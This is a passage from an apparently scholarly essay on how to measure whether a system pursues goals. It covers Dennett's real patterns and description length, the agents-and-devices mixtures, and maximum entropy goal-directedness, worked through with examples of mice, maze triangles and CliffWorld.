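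That comparison is about the amount of calculation, but his definition of a real pattern is about the number of bits in a description. The length of a description does not determine how much calculation it takes to use. A pseudo-random number generator can produce an endless series of digits from a program of a few lines, yet there may be no quick way to reach the billionth digit. A printed table of answers is long but requires no calculation to use.

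In the Game of Life, the physical description is already short. Each cell's next state depends on whether it is on and how many of its neighbours are on, which makes eighteen cases, so eighteen bits are enough to specify the law. Given the starting position and the number of ticks, the law reproduces the entire history of the grid. A verbatim record of that history would take about 10¹⁸ bits, while the starting position takes a few trillion at most. A description in terms of chess mainly saves calculation. It cannot replace the physical description as a compact record of the grid, because nobody could recover the states of the cells from a list of moves.

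The chess description does save bits if the record contains only the moves. Suppose again that each position offers 48 legal moves, six of them good, and that the computer always chooses a good one. A verbatim list of 40 moves takes about 223 bits. Knowing that the computer is trying to win reduces this to about 103, plus the bits needed to state the goal and the rules of chess. The computer's program predicts every move exactly. If the program is a million bits long, describing one game with it takes far more bits than using the goal, but describing 10,000 varied games takes fewer, because the goal still leaves 103 bits to specify in each game. The goal remains a real pattern, since it still gives a shorter description than the verbatim list, but it is no longer part of the shortest description available.

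Ascribing a goal also saves less than it seems to. "It wants to win" is a short phrase, but predicting a move from it requires finding the good moves. A short program could find them by examining every possible continuation, but it would take an extremely long time. People who see a good move at a glance rely on years of practice, which the phrase doesn't include.

Some philosophers have made the saving in calculation part of the criterion for a real pattern. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, says that whether a pattern is real depends on how useful it is to theories, especially for explanation and prediction. Describing a small box of fluid atom by atom takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, and many of its large-scale features would be impossible in practice to calculate from that description, so he counts the fluid as real. Ladyman and Ross, in a definition that McAllister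 quotes, compare descriptions by their logical depth, roughly the time a computer needs to unpack them. Another option is the speed prior, which penalises hypotheses that take long to compute.

Counting the calculation a prediction requires helps the intentional stance, but it also revives the objection from Nozick's Martians, who can trace every cell effortlessly and so have no use for a shortcut. The defender can answer that the Martians could still count the steps and see that the chess player's route is shorter. The number of steps is as objective as the number of bits. However, how much weight a step should get relative to a bit depends on who is predicting, and Dennett's definition doesn't specify it.

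### The choice of language

The number of bits in a description depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians define Kolmogorov complexity by choosing a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and measuring the length of programs written for it. Suñé and Martínez suggest thinking of the choice of machine as the choice of a programming language, such as Python or JavaScript.

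A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters. For any two standard universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To see why, take the shortest program for x on machine V and put a program that makes U simulate V in front of it. The combined program runs on U and outputs x. It is longer than the original only by the length of the simulating program, which is the same for every x.

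The constant matters little for long records but can be decisive for short ones. Suppose it is 2,000 bits. Describing a picture of a million dots with 25% noise by its pattern saves about 189,000 bits, and changing the language cannot wipe out a saving of that size. Dennett's frames allow a saving of at most about 827 bits, so in principle a pattern could appear in one language and not in another. Records of behaviour are often even shorter than these frames.

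In *Composition as pattern*, Petersen (2018) shows how to exploit this. You can take any data, such as one particular frame of pure noise, and store it inside an ordinary universal machine. You then alter the machine so that it prints the frame if its input begins with a 1. If the input begins with a 0, the machine ignores the 0 and runs the rest as usual. On this machine, the frame of noise has a description one bit long. Petersen remarks that Dennett either did not notice this problem or chose not to address it.

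The footnote about proper names does not solve the problem, because the altered machine is a completely general system. It can still describe every frame, using one extra bit for each except the stored one. The invariance theorem does not rule out this machine either. An ordinary machine needs a copy of the stored frame to imitate it, so the constant will be about 900 bits, as large as the apparent saving. A defender of a gerrymandered target could similarly invent a language with one short word for everything the mouse did.

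Petersen recommends using a small machine. He cites the standard textbook on the subject, which suggests keeping the number of states multiplied by the number of symbols below 30, so that there is no room to hide 900 dots in the machine. He also argues that members of a species have similar brains and will mostly agree on what is compressible. Suñé and Martínez accept that a small machine is a sufficient remedy. It seems adequate for preventing blatant cheating, but less adequate for deciding between closely matched goals. "It wants food" is short in English because English has a word for food, but a tiny machine would need a very long program to specify what food is.

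Another safeguard is to fix the language before seeing the data. By the counting argument, a language chosen in advance is very unlikely to have a short name for a frame of noise that nobody has printed yet. The person who altered the machine had to see the frame first, just as someone who tailors a goal to behaviour has to see the behaviour first.

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, is more relaxed about contrived examples, which she calls "philosophically perverse patterns". She holds that a bare definition of a pattern should neither admit nor exclude particular cases. That may be right for a general theory of what exists, but such a permissive definition is not enough to rebut the claim that any behaviour serves some goal.

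### Millhouse on the cost of interpretation

Sending a frame is simple in one respect, because the sender and receiver agree that the data are black and white dots. The chess player in the Game of Life is a harder case. Dennett said that we can predict its moves once we have settled which arrangements of cells stand for which symbols, but he did not count the length of the scheme that matches them.

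Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour, a reading that the practice of data scientists complicates. A model can be excellent at recognising cats in photographs even though nobody could redraw the photographs from its answers. Similarly, a good prediction of a chess move isn't a compressed copy of the grid of cells in the way that "bar code, with these exceptions" is a compressed copy of a frame.

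Millhouse's later work makes interpretation part of the measure. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, he argues that the more complex an interpretation we need to find a pattern in a system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. In the summary's example, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with seeing things from another person's point of view. They did this to warn colleagues how easily one can read a pattern into such data.

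*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, also by Millhouse, formalizes the idea to decide what a physical system is computing. An interpretation has two parts. One maps the states of the physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other specifies what one would have to do to the system to give the machine each of its inputs. Anything that would happen in the machine under some condition must correspond to something that would happen in the physical system. The best interpretation that passes this test is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

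Suppose that someone claims to see a game of chess in the flickering of a candle. They can match each flicker to the next move of a famous game, but they need a separate entry for every move, so the table is as long as the game and fits only that game. Millhouse's criterion counts the table's length against the interpretation. For a chess-playing machine built in the Game of Life, one modest table of symbols would serve for every game it ever plays. The requirement about what would happen in other circumstances is also a problem for the claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world. If the lectern believed this, we should be able to persuade it that the centre was elsewhere, and it would then set off, but nothing we could do to a lectern would count as persuading it.

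### From the shortest program to the bits a prediction costs

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. An observer who finds a short description has shown that there is a pattern, but there is no general method for showing that there isn't one. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, therefore replaces it with a quantity that people, and perhaps brains, can calculate. He calls it total description length:

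TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data given the model. With an agreed code and a limited set of models, one chooses the model with the lowest total.

Gładziejewski's example is the string 0110111001101110. Model A is "repeat 01 eight times", which takes two bits if we ignore the instruction to repeat, and gets ten digits wrong. Model B is "repeat 01101111 twice", which takes eight bits and gets two wrong. Model C is the string itself. Gładziejewski adds one bit for each error, so the totals are 12, 10 and 16, and Model B is the best of the three.

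The example shows how the method works, but it counts too few bits for errors, because the receiver has to know which digits are wrong. Picking out ten positions from sixteen takes about 13 bits, and picking out two takes about seven. Models A and B then both come to about 15 bits, barely fewer than the 16 needed to copy the string, and they lose that advantage if the sender must also say how many errors there are. A model that writes 01101110 twice is better than either, since it reproduces the string exactly in eight bits. With only sixteen digits, the ranking depends on details of the code and on which models someone thought to include.

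Gładziejewski uses total description length to connect Dennett's patterns with theories that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and processes only the errors. He suggests that people acquire their everyday picture of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. He sets aside the question of which patterns are best. The answer depends on how much detail one is willing to lose, how accurate one needs to be and how much computation one can do.

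His argument uses probability. In Bayesian inference, the probability of a model given the data is proportional to the model's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data given the model. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so likely events get short codes. Taking negative logarithms therefore turns the prior into the length of the model, and the probability of the data given the model into the length of the data given the model. The most probable model is then the one that gives the shortest total description.

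The second of these terms is the base-2 log score with its sign changed. The hypothesis that the mouse gets the cheese four times in five uses an average of 0.72 bits per move, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Over ten moves it saves only 2.8 bits, probably fewer than it takes to state the hypothesis, but over a thousand moves it saves 278.

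## Scoring a goal against a mechanism and against chance

Total description length ranks the models an observer has thought of, but the observer must still decide which models to compare a goal with. Two formal versions of Dennett's idea differ mainly on this point. In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare goals with mechanisms, which are rules that turn what a system senses directly into what it does. MacDermott and colleagues, who supplied the example of the mouse and the cheese, compare goals with random choice. A good mechanism is harder to beat than chance, so the same behaviour can pass the test against chance and fail the test against mechanisms.

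### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. An observer can describe it as a *device* by stating a rule for the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. To describe it as an *agent*, the observer states a utility function and expects the system to choose the outputs that maximize its utility, apart from some mistakes. Every system can be described both ways. They intend the device description to correspond to Dennett's physical stance, although a rule such as "turn right at a wall" doesn't involve physics and looks more like the design stance.

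Neither side relies on a single hypothesis. Each is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. If device d has the weight w_d, the device mixture gives the observed outputs the probability

M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, d)

and the agent mixture, M_g, is a similar sum over goals. The weights on each side add up to one. An observer can therefore add as many goals as he likes, but each new goal takes weight away from the others.

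The observer starts by treating the two sides as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues call this probability subjective, because an observer with other background knowledge would choose other weights.

They tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, then calculated how well each mixture predicted those moves. They report *negative log likelihoods*, which are log scores with the sign changed, so lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Guessing one of the four moves at random scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

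The devices in this maze react only to the kind of cell in front of them (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and to their own last move, which makes 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ strict rules, or about 280 trillion. The mixture also covers rules that leave some moves to chance, and it updates its probabilities as the triangle moves. The first time a situation comes up, the mixture gives each move a probability of one quarter. If the triangle has made the same move on all n earlier occasions, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4).

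The agents, by contrast, know the whole map. Each wants one of the balloons, and the four goals have equal weight. An agent makes one of the best moves toward its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The mixture covers every value of ε from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't have to know in advance how competent the triangle is. Suppose the triangle makes 30 moves, each of them the only best move toward the same balloon. The agent mixture then has a loss of 4.8 nats, of which ln 31 = 3.4 arises because the observer didn't know the triangle would be perfect and ln 4 = 1.4 because the observer didn't know which balloon it wanted. Random guessing would have a loss of 41.6 nats. In open ground two moves are often equally good, and each choice between them adds 0.69 nats to the agent mixture's loss.

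### Results in the maze

| What the triangle did | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took a detour to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds. For the triangle that ran in circles, the odds are more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. Guessing its 25 moves at random would take 34.7 nats. No desire for a balloon explains going in circles, so the agent mixture did worse than guessing. A rule explains it easily. A triangle that turned right at every step in open space would meet only four situations, one for each direction of travel, and the device mixture would need about 18 nats for 25 moves.

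When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one in favour of an agent. When it took a detour to the blue balloon, they were nearly 100,000 to one, although it used 66 moves and could have used 36. The less efficient run provided stronger evidence because it contained more moves for a good description to predict, and because the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident. The posterior probability therefore measures how much evidence there is for describing the system by a goal, not how well the system pursues that goal.

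The random run shows the problem with comparing only two hypotheses. The formula gives a 92% probability that the run came from a device, but only because the device mixture predicted it less badly than the other mixture did. Both did worse than random guessing, which has a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 moves. If we add random guessing as a third hypothesis and treat all three as equally likely at the start, random guessing gets about 95% of the probability.

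In another run the triangle followed the walls and was again classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" seems to make it unnecessary to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. That is probably correct, but the experiment didn't test it, because the agent mixture allowed only desires for a balloon as goals, not avoiding walls.

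The experiments allowed only four goals, a desire for a red, green, blue or magenta balloon, so an observer could not tailor a goal to the route. This limits the experiments as evidence about goals chosen after the fact. The method was good at separating runs that suited one of these sensible goals from runs that suited none, but it was never tested on a gerrymandered goal.

The model of mistakes is also crude, because it assumes that an agent that errs with probability ε is equally likely to make any of the wrong moves. Stich's boy at the lemonade stand made a mistake typical of children doing sums, and a beginner at chess loses to a master through blunders that a coach could predict. A rule describing those blunders would predict the beginner's moves better than this model does, even though the beginner is certainly trying to win.

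### What it costs to change the goal

People often change their minds on the way somewhere. In one run, the triangle seemed to be heading for one balloon but turned partway and headed for the green one. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps a single goal did much worse on this run than the device mixture, at 92.1 nats against 64.5, which makes the odds about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

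Orseau and colleagues therefore used a *switching prior*, which gives some weight to every possible sequence of goals. At step t, it assigns probability 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal and t/(t + 1) to no change. If the goal never changes, the no-change probabilities multiply to 1/(t + 1), so the penalty for allowing changes that don't happen is at most ln(t + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. A change that does happen adds a penalty of about ln(t + 1) for its timing and ln 4 for the choice of a new balloon, which total 4.4 nats at step 20.

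With this prior the agent mixture needed only 30.3 nats, and the odds became hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent. Even if an observer decided to allow changes of goal after seeing the route, choosing between the two versions would add only ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

The switching prior also limits the excuses that Dennett's method allows when a prediction fails. An observer can always say "it changed its mind", but each change of goal adds a penalty. Suppose an observer fits a random walk by ascribing a new goal at every step. Each change adds a penalty of ln(t + 1) + ln 4, whereas guessing the move adds ln 4, so the observer would do better to guess. A change of goal is worth ascribing only if the new goal then predicts enough moves to offset the penalty for the change.

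### Universal and speed priors

A more general method would need weights for every possible device and every possible goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a device the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. This is Solomonoff's prior, which they call *universal* because it covers every rule a computer can follow. Observers who use it will eventually predict any computable behaviour almost as well as if they had known the rule from the start.

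However, a prior this broad blurs the distinction between devices and agents. A program that contains a map, a goal and a planning routine, and that prints the best move, is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. Suppose the planning routine takes 5,000 bits. Then, again by the invariance theorem, every agent has a matching device that makes the same predictions and is only about 5,000 bits longer. The device mixture can therefore never fall more than about 5,000 bits behind, however long the system pursues its goal.

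A lead of 5,000 bits would still be overwhelming. With four possible moves, a goal can save at most two bits per step, so the lead would need at least 2,500 steps to reach its limit. But the limit depends on how long a planning routine is in the chosen programming language, and it would almost vanish in a language with a built-in planner. Two observers who chose different programming languages could therefore still disagree after watching the same animal for a lifetime.

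The *speed prior* reduces the problem by also penalizing computing time. In the usual version, a program loses half its weight each time its running time doubles. This penalizes a device for all the planning it does, so a device that plans loses much more weight than one that reacts by a simple rule. Orseau and colleagues don't penalize agents for planning, though, which creates the opposite problem. Their agents may use the Bellman equation, which works out the value of an action from the value of the situations it leads to, without any penalty. If an observer can redescribe every device as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device, the agent description avoids the time penalty, and everything may start to look like an agent.

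They compensate by counting a goal's length twice, which gives the goal a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This lowers the weight of gerrymandered targets, but also of any goal that really is complicated. They don't derive the factor of two, and the maze experiments used neither prior.

### A goal for every fixed behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* shows how much depends on these weights by proving that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some goal. It describes a goal as a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that sends a signal when the system succeeds. The system may not be able to detect the signal, and an ideal system acts to make at least one success as likely as possible.

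The proof that a suitable goal exists is simple. Take any policy that always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Imagine an environment in which the system must do exactly what that policy does, and in which it loses all hope of success the first time it does anything else. No other policy is as good there. The theorem's other half is that a policy involving chance is never the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do equally well. (This can fail if the system's abilities are limited. For a driver who has no memory and cannot tell one exit from the next, tossing a coin may be the best policy.)

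*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and presents it as a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains the proofs and questions whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

Their theorem rules out any test that calls a system an agent whenever some goal makes its behaviour optimal. The agent-device comparison is a different test because it also considers the goal's prior weight. The environment in the proof has to specify the system's response to every history, so its description is as long as the policy's, and a prior based on length would give it very little weight. In the maze, the restriction to four balloons likewise excluded goals tailored to the behaviour. But the theorem does mean that optimality by itself is no evidence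 of agency, so if the weights on goals are arbitrary, the probability that the system is an agent is arbitrary too.

McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework lacks this part of Dennett's idea. The framework determines which goals an observer can consistently ascribe to a system, but not which of those goals are more natural or useful. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what real systems can compute and remember.

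### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the question of which mechanisms to include by using random choice as the baseline. They also model mistakes differently, assuming that a system pursuing a goal makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

The method starts from a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. In the mouse's case, the position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer chooses a variable to treat as the decision (the move), another to treat as the target (getting the cheese) and a utility function over the target.

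The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese does not specify how good it is at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that the mouse could achieve. For each one they take the policy that achieves it with the most *entropy*, or randomness, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. When there is only one decision to make, these policies have the form

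π_β(move | situation) = exp(β × U(move)) / Σ exp(β × U(any move))

where U is the average utility of a move in that situation and the sum covers all the available moves. The number β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best move more and more reliably. The score of an actual policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(move | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

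Here n is the number of moves available, the sum covers all decisions, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior. The score is the number of nats by which the best version of the goal hypothesis beats random guessing.

The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The table shows how well we can predict its moves by assuming various levels of rationality.

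| β | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 |

The best value is β = ln 2, or 0.69, which gives the earlier score of 0.19 nats. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69 nats. An observer who assumed that the real mouse was almost perfectly rational, with β = 2, would predict its moves worse than a coin toss does, because the observer would give each miss a very low probability. In general, the best β is the one at which the predicted policy earns as much utility as the real one, which is 0.6 per trial here. A computer can therefore search for the best β by raising it when the real system earns more than the model and lowering it when the real system earns less.

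Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. A mouse that gains 2 from the cheese and loses 2 without it has the same preferences as before. If an observer always used β = 1, doubling the utilities would improve a perfect mouse's log score from −0.13 to −0.018. When the observer fits β instead, β halves and the score stays the same.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits a measure of how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they note that one could give such scores a minus sign. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions, so a perfect mouse scores 6.9 over ten trials. As with the triangle's detour, a higher total can mean only that there was more behaviour to predict.

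If the system's decisions can't affect the target, the score is zero, which deals with the stone in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. They add the case of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, and argue that whether it counts as seeking black holes depends on how the observer sets up the model. But if both moves bring the same utility, the model predicts random choice at every β, and the score is again zero. A score of zero means there is no evidence for the goal, which seems right when nothing the system could do would make a difference.

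Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents is harder to answer. Two mice smell the same cheese and choose their moves at the same time. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. The predictions of the cheese hypothesis depend on what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that calculating the best play in such cases quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.

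A low score can also reflect lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore gives a score of 1 to a system that does as well as its abilities allow, while random play still scores 0. If the mouse's nose is right only four times in five, it can't average more than 0.6, so it scores 1 on this scale, compared with 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 on the other. This method requires measuring abilities separately, and its score measures performance rather than prediction. The difficulty of the task matters too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a language model agent's moves through a series of grids with the optimal moves. The share of its moves that were optimal fell steadily as its distance from the goal grew, up to about 20 steps.

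### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind blows it one square further up than the move alone would take it. The system receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

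They calculated two scores for each policy. For the first, they used the rewards just described as the utility function. For the second, they treated the utility function as unknown and used a small neural network to search for the function over squares that made the behaviour most predictable.

The first experiment started with a policy that makes the best move and replaced a growing share of its moves with random ones. Both scores fell toward zero, as they should. With 10% random moves, the score for the true rewards was 2.4 and the score for the network's utility function was 26.1. With 50% they were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 70% they were 0.003 and 0.10.

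At 10%, a utility function that the network had fitted to the behaviour predicted it far better than the rewards for which the underlying policy was optimal. This is probably because of how the observer models mistakes. Under that model, a system that wants to avoid a loss of 10 should hardly ever step off the cliff, but these policies made random moves just as often at the edge as anywhere else. To allow for this, the observer has to assume a low β, which weakens every other prediction. The network could instead find a utility function that made the same mistakes less surprising. An observer who trusted the highest score would therefore have ascribed the wrong goal.

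In the second experiment, the policies were optimal but the task became easier, because the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true rewards | Score for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true rewards falls as the task gets easier, because success is then weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score does fall overall, although it rises slightly between three squares and four. The score for the fitted function stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior more precisely than the true one, which rewards the other goal squares equally.

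In the first row, the score for an unknown utility function averaged 34.3 over several runs, lower than the 37.8 for the true rewards. It is supposed to be the highest score that any function in the class achieves, so it should be at least as high as the score for the true rewards if the network can represent them. The search can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

These scores do not penalize the complexity of the fitted function. The network had a hidden layer of 256 units and could represent a great many utility functions. By the description-length argument, an observer who picks the best of them should also count the bits needed to specify that choice.

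### What the goal may be about

The score depends heavily on which variables the observer allows as targets. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions may be the target and the class of utility functions is rich enough. Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese and turns left on prime-numbered dates and right on all others. Let the utility function assign 1 to the turn the mouse makes on each date and 0 to the other turn. Only the mouse's policy then maximizes utility. As β grows, the predicted probability of each of its turns approaches 1, and the score approaches ln 2 per move, the same as for a mouse that always finds the cheese.

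This is the gerrymandered target again, and comparing it with chance does not exclude it. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very insightful.

They give two ways to avoid this result. An observer can exclude the system's actions from the target and consider only their effects, such as which square the system is on, or can allow any target but penalise complicated utility functions, as the universal prior does. They chose the first approach in CliffWorld.

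Excluding actions works because the effects of an action don't usually reveal everything about it. The mouse that consults the calendar gets the cheese about half the time. If the target is the cheese, no utility function predicts the mouse's turns better than chance, so the mouse scores zero. But in a grid, an observer can often infer the moves from the squares. If a system walks along a winding path to a corner and stays there, an observer can assign high utility to the squares on the path and low utility to all the others, which comes close to listing the system's moves. A penalty for complexity would still count against such a function, since it would have to specify the path. But complexity depends on the language, a problem Petersen also raised about Dennett's frames.

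An observer can also miss a goal by leaving out the variable it concerns. An observer who recorded only the temperature of the mouse's cage would find no sign that the mouse was seeking cheese. The score also changes if the observer replaces a yes-or-no target with one that has many values. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. They also concede that the score applies only to the conditions in which the observer measured it.

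They prove that when a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, as often happens, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. In their example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so observers don't have to wait a week to find evidence of a goal. But the highest score will also tend to go to an intermediate outcome, even when the system cares only about a later one.

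Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a utility function at random and finds the best policy for it, and the second picks a policy at random. They score a policy by how many times more often the first method produces it than the second, without looking for the best goal. A policy that suits many goals gets a high ratio. To favour simple goals, they also use utility functions that are close to zero almost everywhere. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to guess which method produced each policy.

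In small artificial environments, the classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy made the system stay where it was, and optimal policies did this less often. When Xu and Rivera made the effects of actions random, the difference largely disappeared. They drew 10,000 utility functions, and the most common optimal policy turned up only one to three times. In an environment without structure, nearly every policy suits about as many goals as any other, so counting the goals each policy suits cannot distinguish them. In a simulated taxi game, they altered 70 to 80 of each trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as evidence that the classifiers had learned something other than goal-directedness, such as how often the taxi stayed put.

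### Beating chance and losing to a mechanism

The circling triangle shows how the baseline affects the score. Suppose the triangle goes clockwise around a block of four squares for 100 moves. Guessing at random gives a total log loss of 138.6 nats.

An observer who can use only squares as targets can say that the triangle wants to be on those four squares. From each of them, two of the four possible moves keep it on the block, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Each actual move therefore has a probability of one half under this goal, and the total log loss over the 100 moves is 69.3 nats. The goal's score against chance is also 69.3 nats, half the maximum, which would normally count as strong evidence of a goal.

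No fixed utility function over squares can do better. If the squares are A, B, C and D in clockwise order, the triangle goes from A to B when it could have gone to D, and from C to D when it could have gone to B. It would have to prefer B to D when at A, and D to B when at C. Sen said revealed preference does rule out this kind of inconsistency.

The device mixture learns to turn right. Each of its four situations comes up 25 times, always with the same response, and its total log loss is 32.4 nats. The goal's loss is therefore 69 nats lower than chance and 37 nats higher than the mechanism's. After only 25 moves, the goal would have been slightly ahead, at 17.3 nats to 18.1, because the device mixture has to learn its rule from the moves, while the goal's score includes no penalty for the observer's naming of the four squares.

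Once the observer knows the triangle's rule, the triangle's goal adds nothing, just as a thermostat's goal adds nothing for someone with the wiring diagram. An observer could adapt the formula for maximum entropy goal-directedness to detect such cases, since the formula's second term can be any prediction made without reference to goals. If the observer replaces the random guess in that term with the device mixture, the circling triangle's score drops from +69 to −37.

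## Testing a goal under conditions it was not fitted to

The scores in the balloon maze and in CliffWorld measure how well a goal describes behaviour the observer has already recorded. MacDermott and colleagues note that, as a result, two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose two mice behave alike except at the entrance to a maze, where one turns into a passage with cheese and the other into an empty one. An observer will collect plenty of evidence that the first mouse wants cheese and none about the second, although the second would have gone for the cheese just as eagerly if it had turned the other way.

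They suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones. A true goal should still predict behaviour after the change, whereas a spurious one may have fitted only because it was correlated with the true goal in the original conditions. They leave this idea to future work.

### Naming the goal first

The observer has to write down what the system wants, what it believes about its surroundings and how reliably it gets what it wants before looking at any new behaviour. A goal alone predicts nothing. A mouse that wants cheese will go left if it believes the cheese is on the left, wherever the cheese is, and a mouse with no sense of smell may go anywhere. The observer then writes down the rival hypotheses in the same detail, chooses conditions in which the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and scores them all against what the system does.

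The predictions have to be definite. Dennett remarked that an astrologer's prediction comes true either by luck or because it is so vague that almost any event could count as confirming it. The log score does not reward vagueness, because a hypothesis must divide a total probability of one among the possible outcomes, and an observer who favors none of them scores at chance level.

McGregor and colleagues proved that some goal always fits the behaviour of a system that behaves deterministically. This procedure instead tests whether a named goal predicts what the system will do next, and a goal can fail that test. Even if the observer tried a thousand goals on the old behaviour before settling on one, that search gives the chosen goal no advantage on the new behaviour.

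But this holds only if the observer settles on one goal, or a few. If the new test consists of five choices between left and right, it has only 32 possible outcomes. An observer who tests a thousand arbitrary goals should expect about 31 of them to match all five choices by luck.

### The mouse and the corner

Suppose a mouse has run through ten mazes, and the cheese was always in the top-right corner. One observer says the mouse wants to reach the cheese, and another says it wants to reach the corner. Both expect the mouse to go to its goal nine times in ten. It went to the corner every time, so both hypotheses gave each of the ten choices a probability of 0.9, and we can't tell from the record which is right.

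Now the experimenter moves the cheese. In each of five new mazes, the mouse comes to a junction where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner, and it takes the path to the cheese all five times. Each of these choices had a probability of 0.9 under the cheese hypothesis and 0.1 under the corner hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Log score on ten old choices | Log score on five new choices |
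|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | −1.05 | 5 ln 0.9 = −0.53 |
| Reach the corner | −1.05 | 5 ln 0.1 = −11.51 |
| Make the ten turns on a list | 0 | −3.47 |
| Coin toss | −6.93 | −3.47 |

The new choices are 9⁵, or 59,049, times as likely if the goal is the cheese as they are if it is the corner. Even someone who first thought the corner a thousand times more likely should now favour the cheese by about 59 to 1.

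The list of old turns scores at chance level in the new mazes. The evidence against it is about 19 to 1, much weaker than the evidence against the corner, because it yields no predictions that could be badly wrong.

These odds assume that each choice was a separate opportunity for the hypothesis to fail. If the experimenter moves the cheese once and the mouse makes the same turn five times, the last four turns may be habit, and the odds could be as low as 9 to 1. Moving the cheese to five different places is a better test.

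The observer must also keep the assumed competence fixed. MacDermott and colleagues fit the rationality number β to the behaviour they are scoring, and a negative β lets avoidance score as highly as pursuit. At these junctions, a mouse that always goes to the cheese also always avoids the corner. If the observer refitted β to the new choices, both hypotheses would score the maximum of 3.47 nats above the coin, and the test would not distinguish them. With the competence of 0.9 carried over from the old mazes, the cheese hypothesis scores 2.94 nats above the coin and the corner hypothesis scores 8.05 below it.

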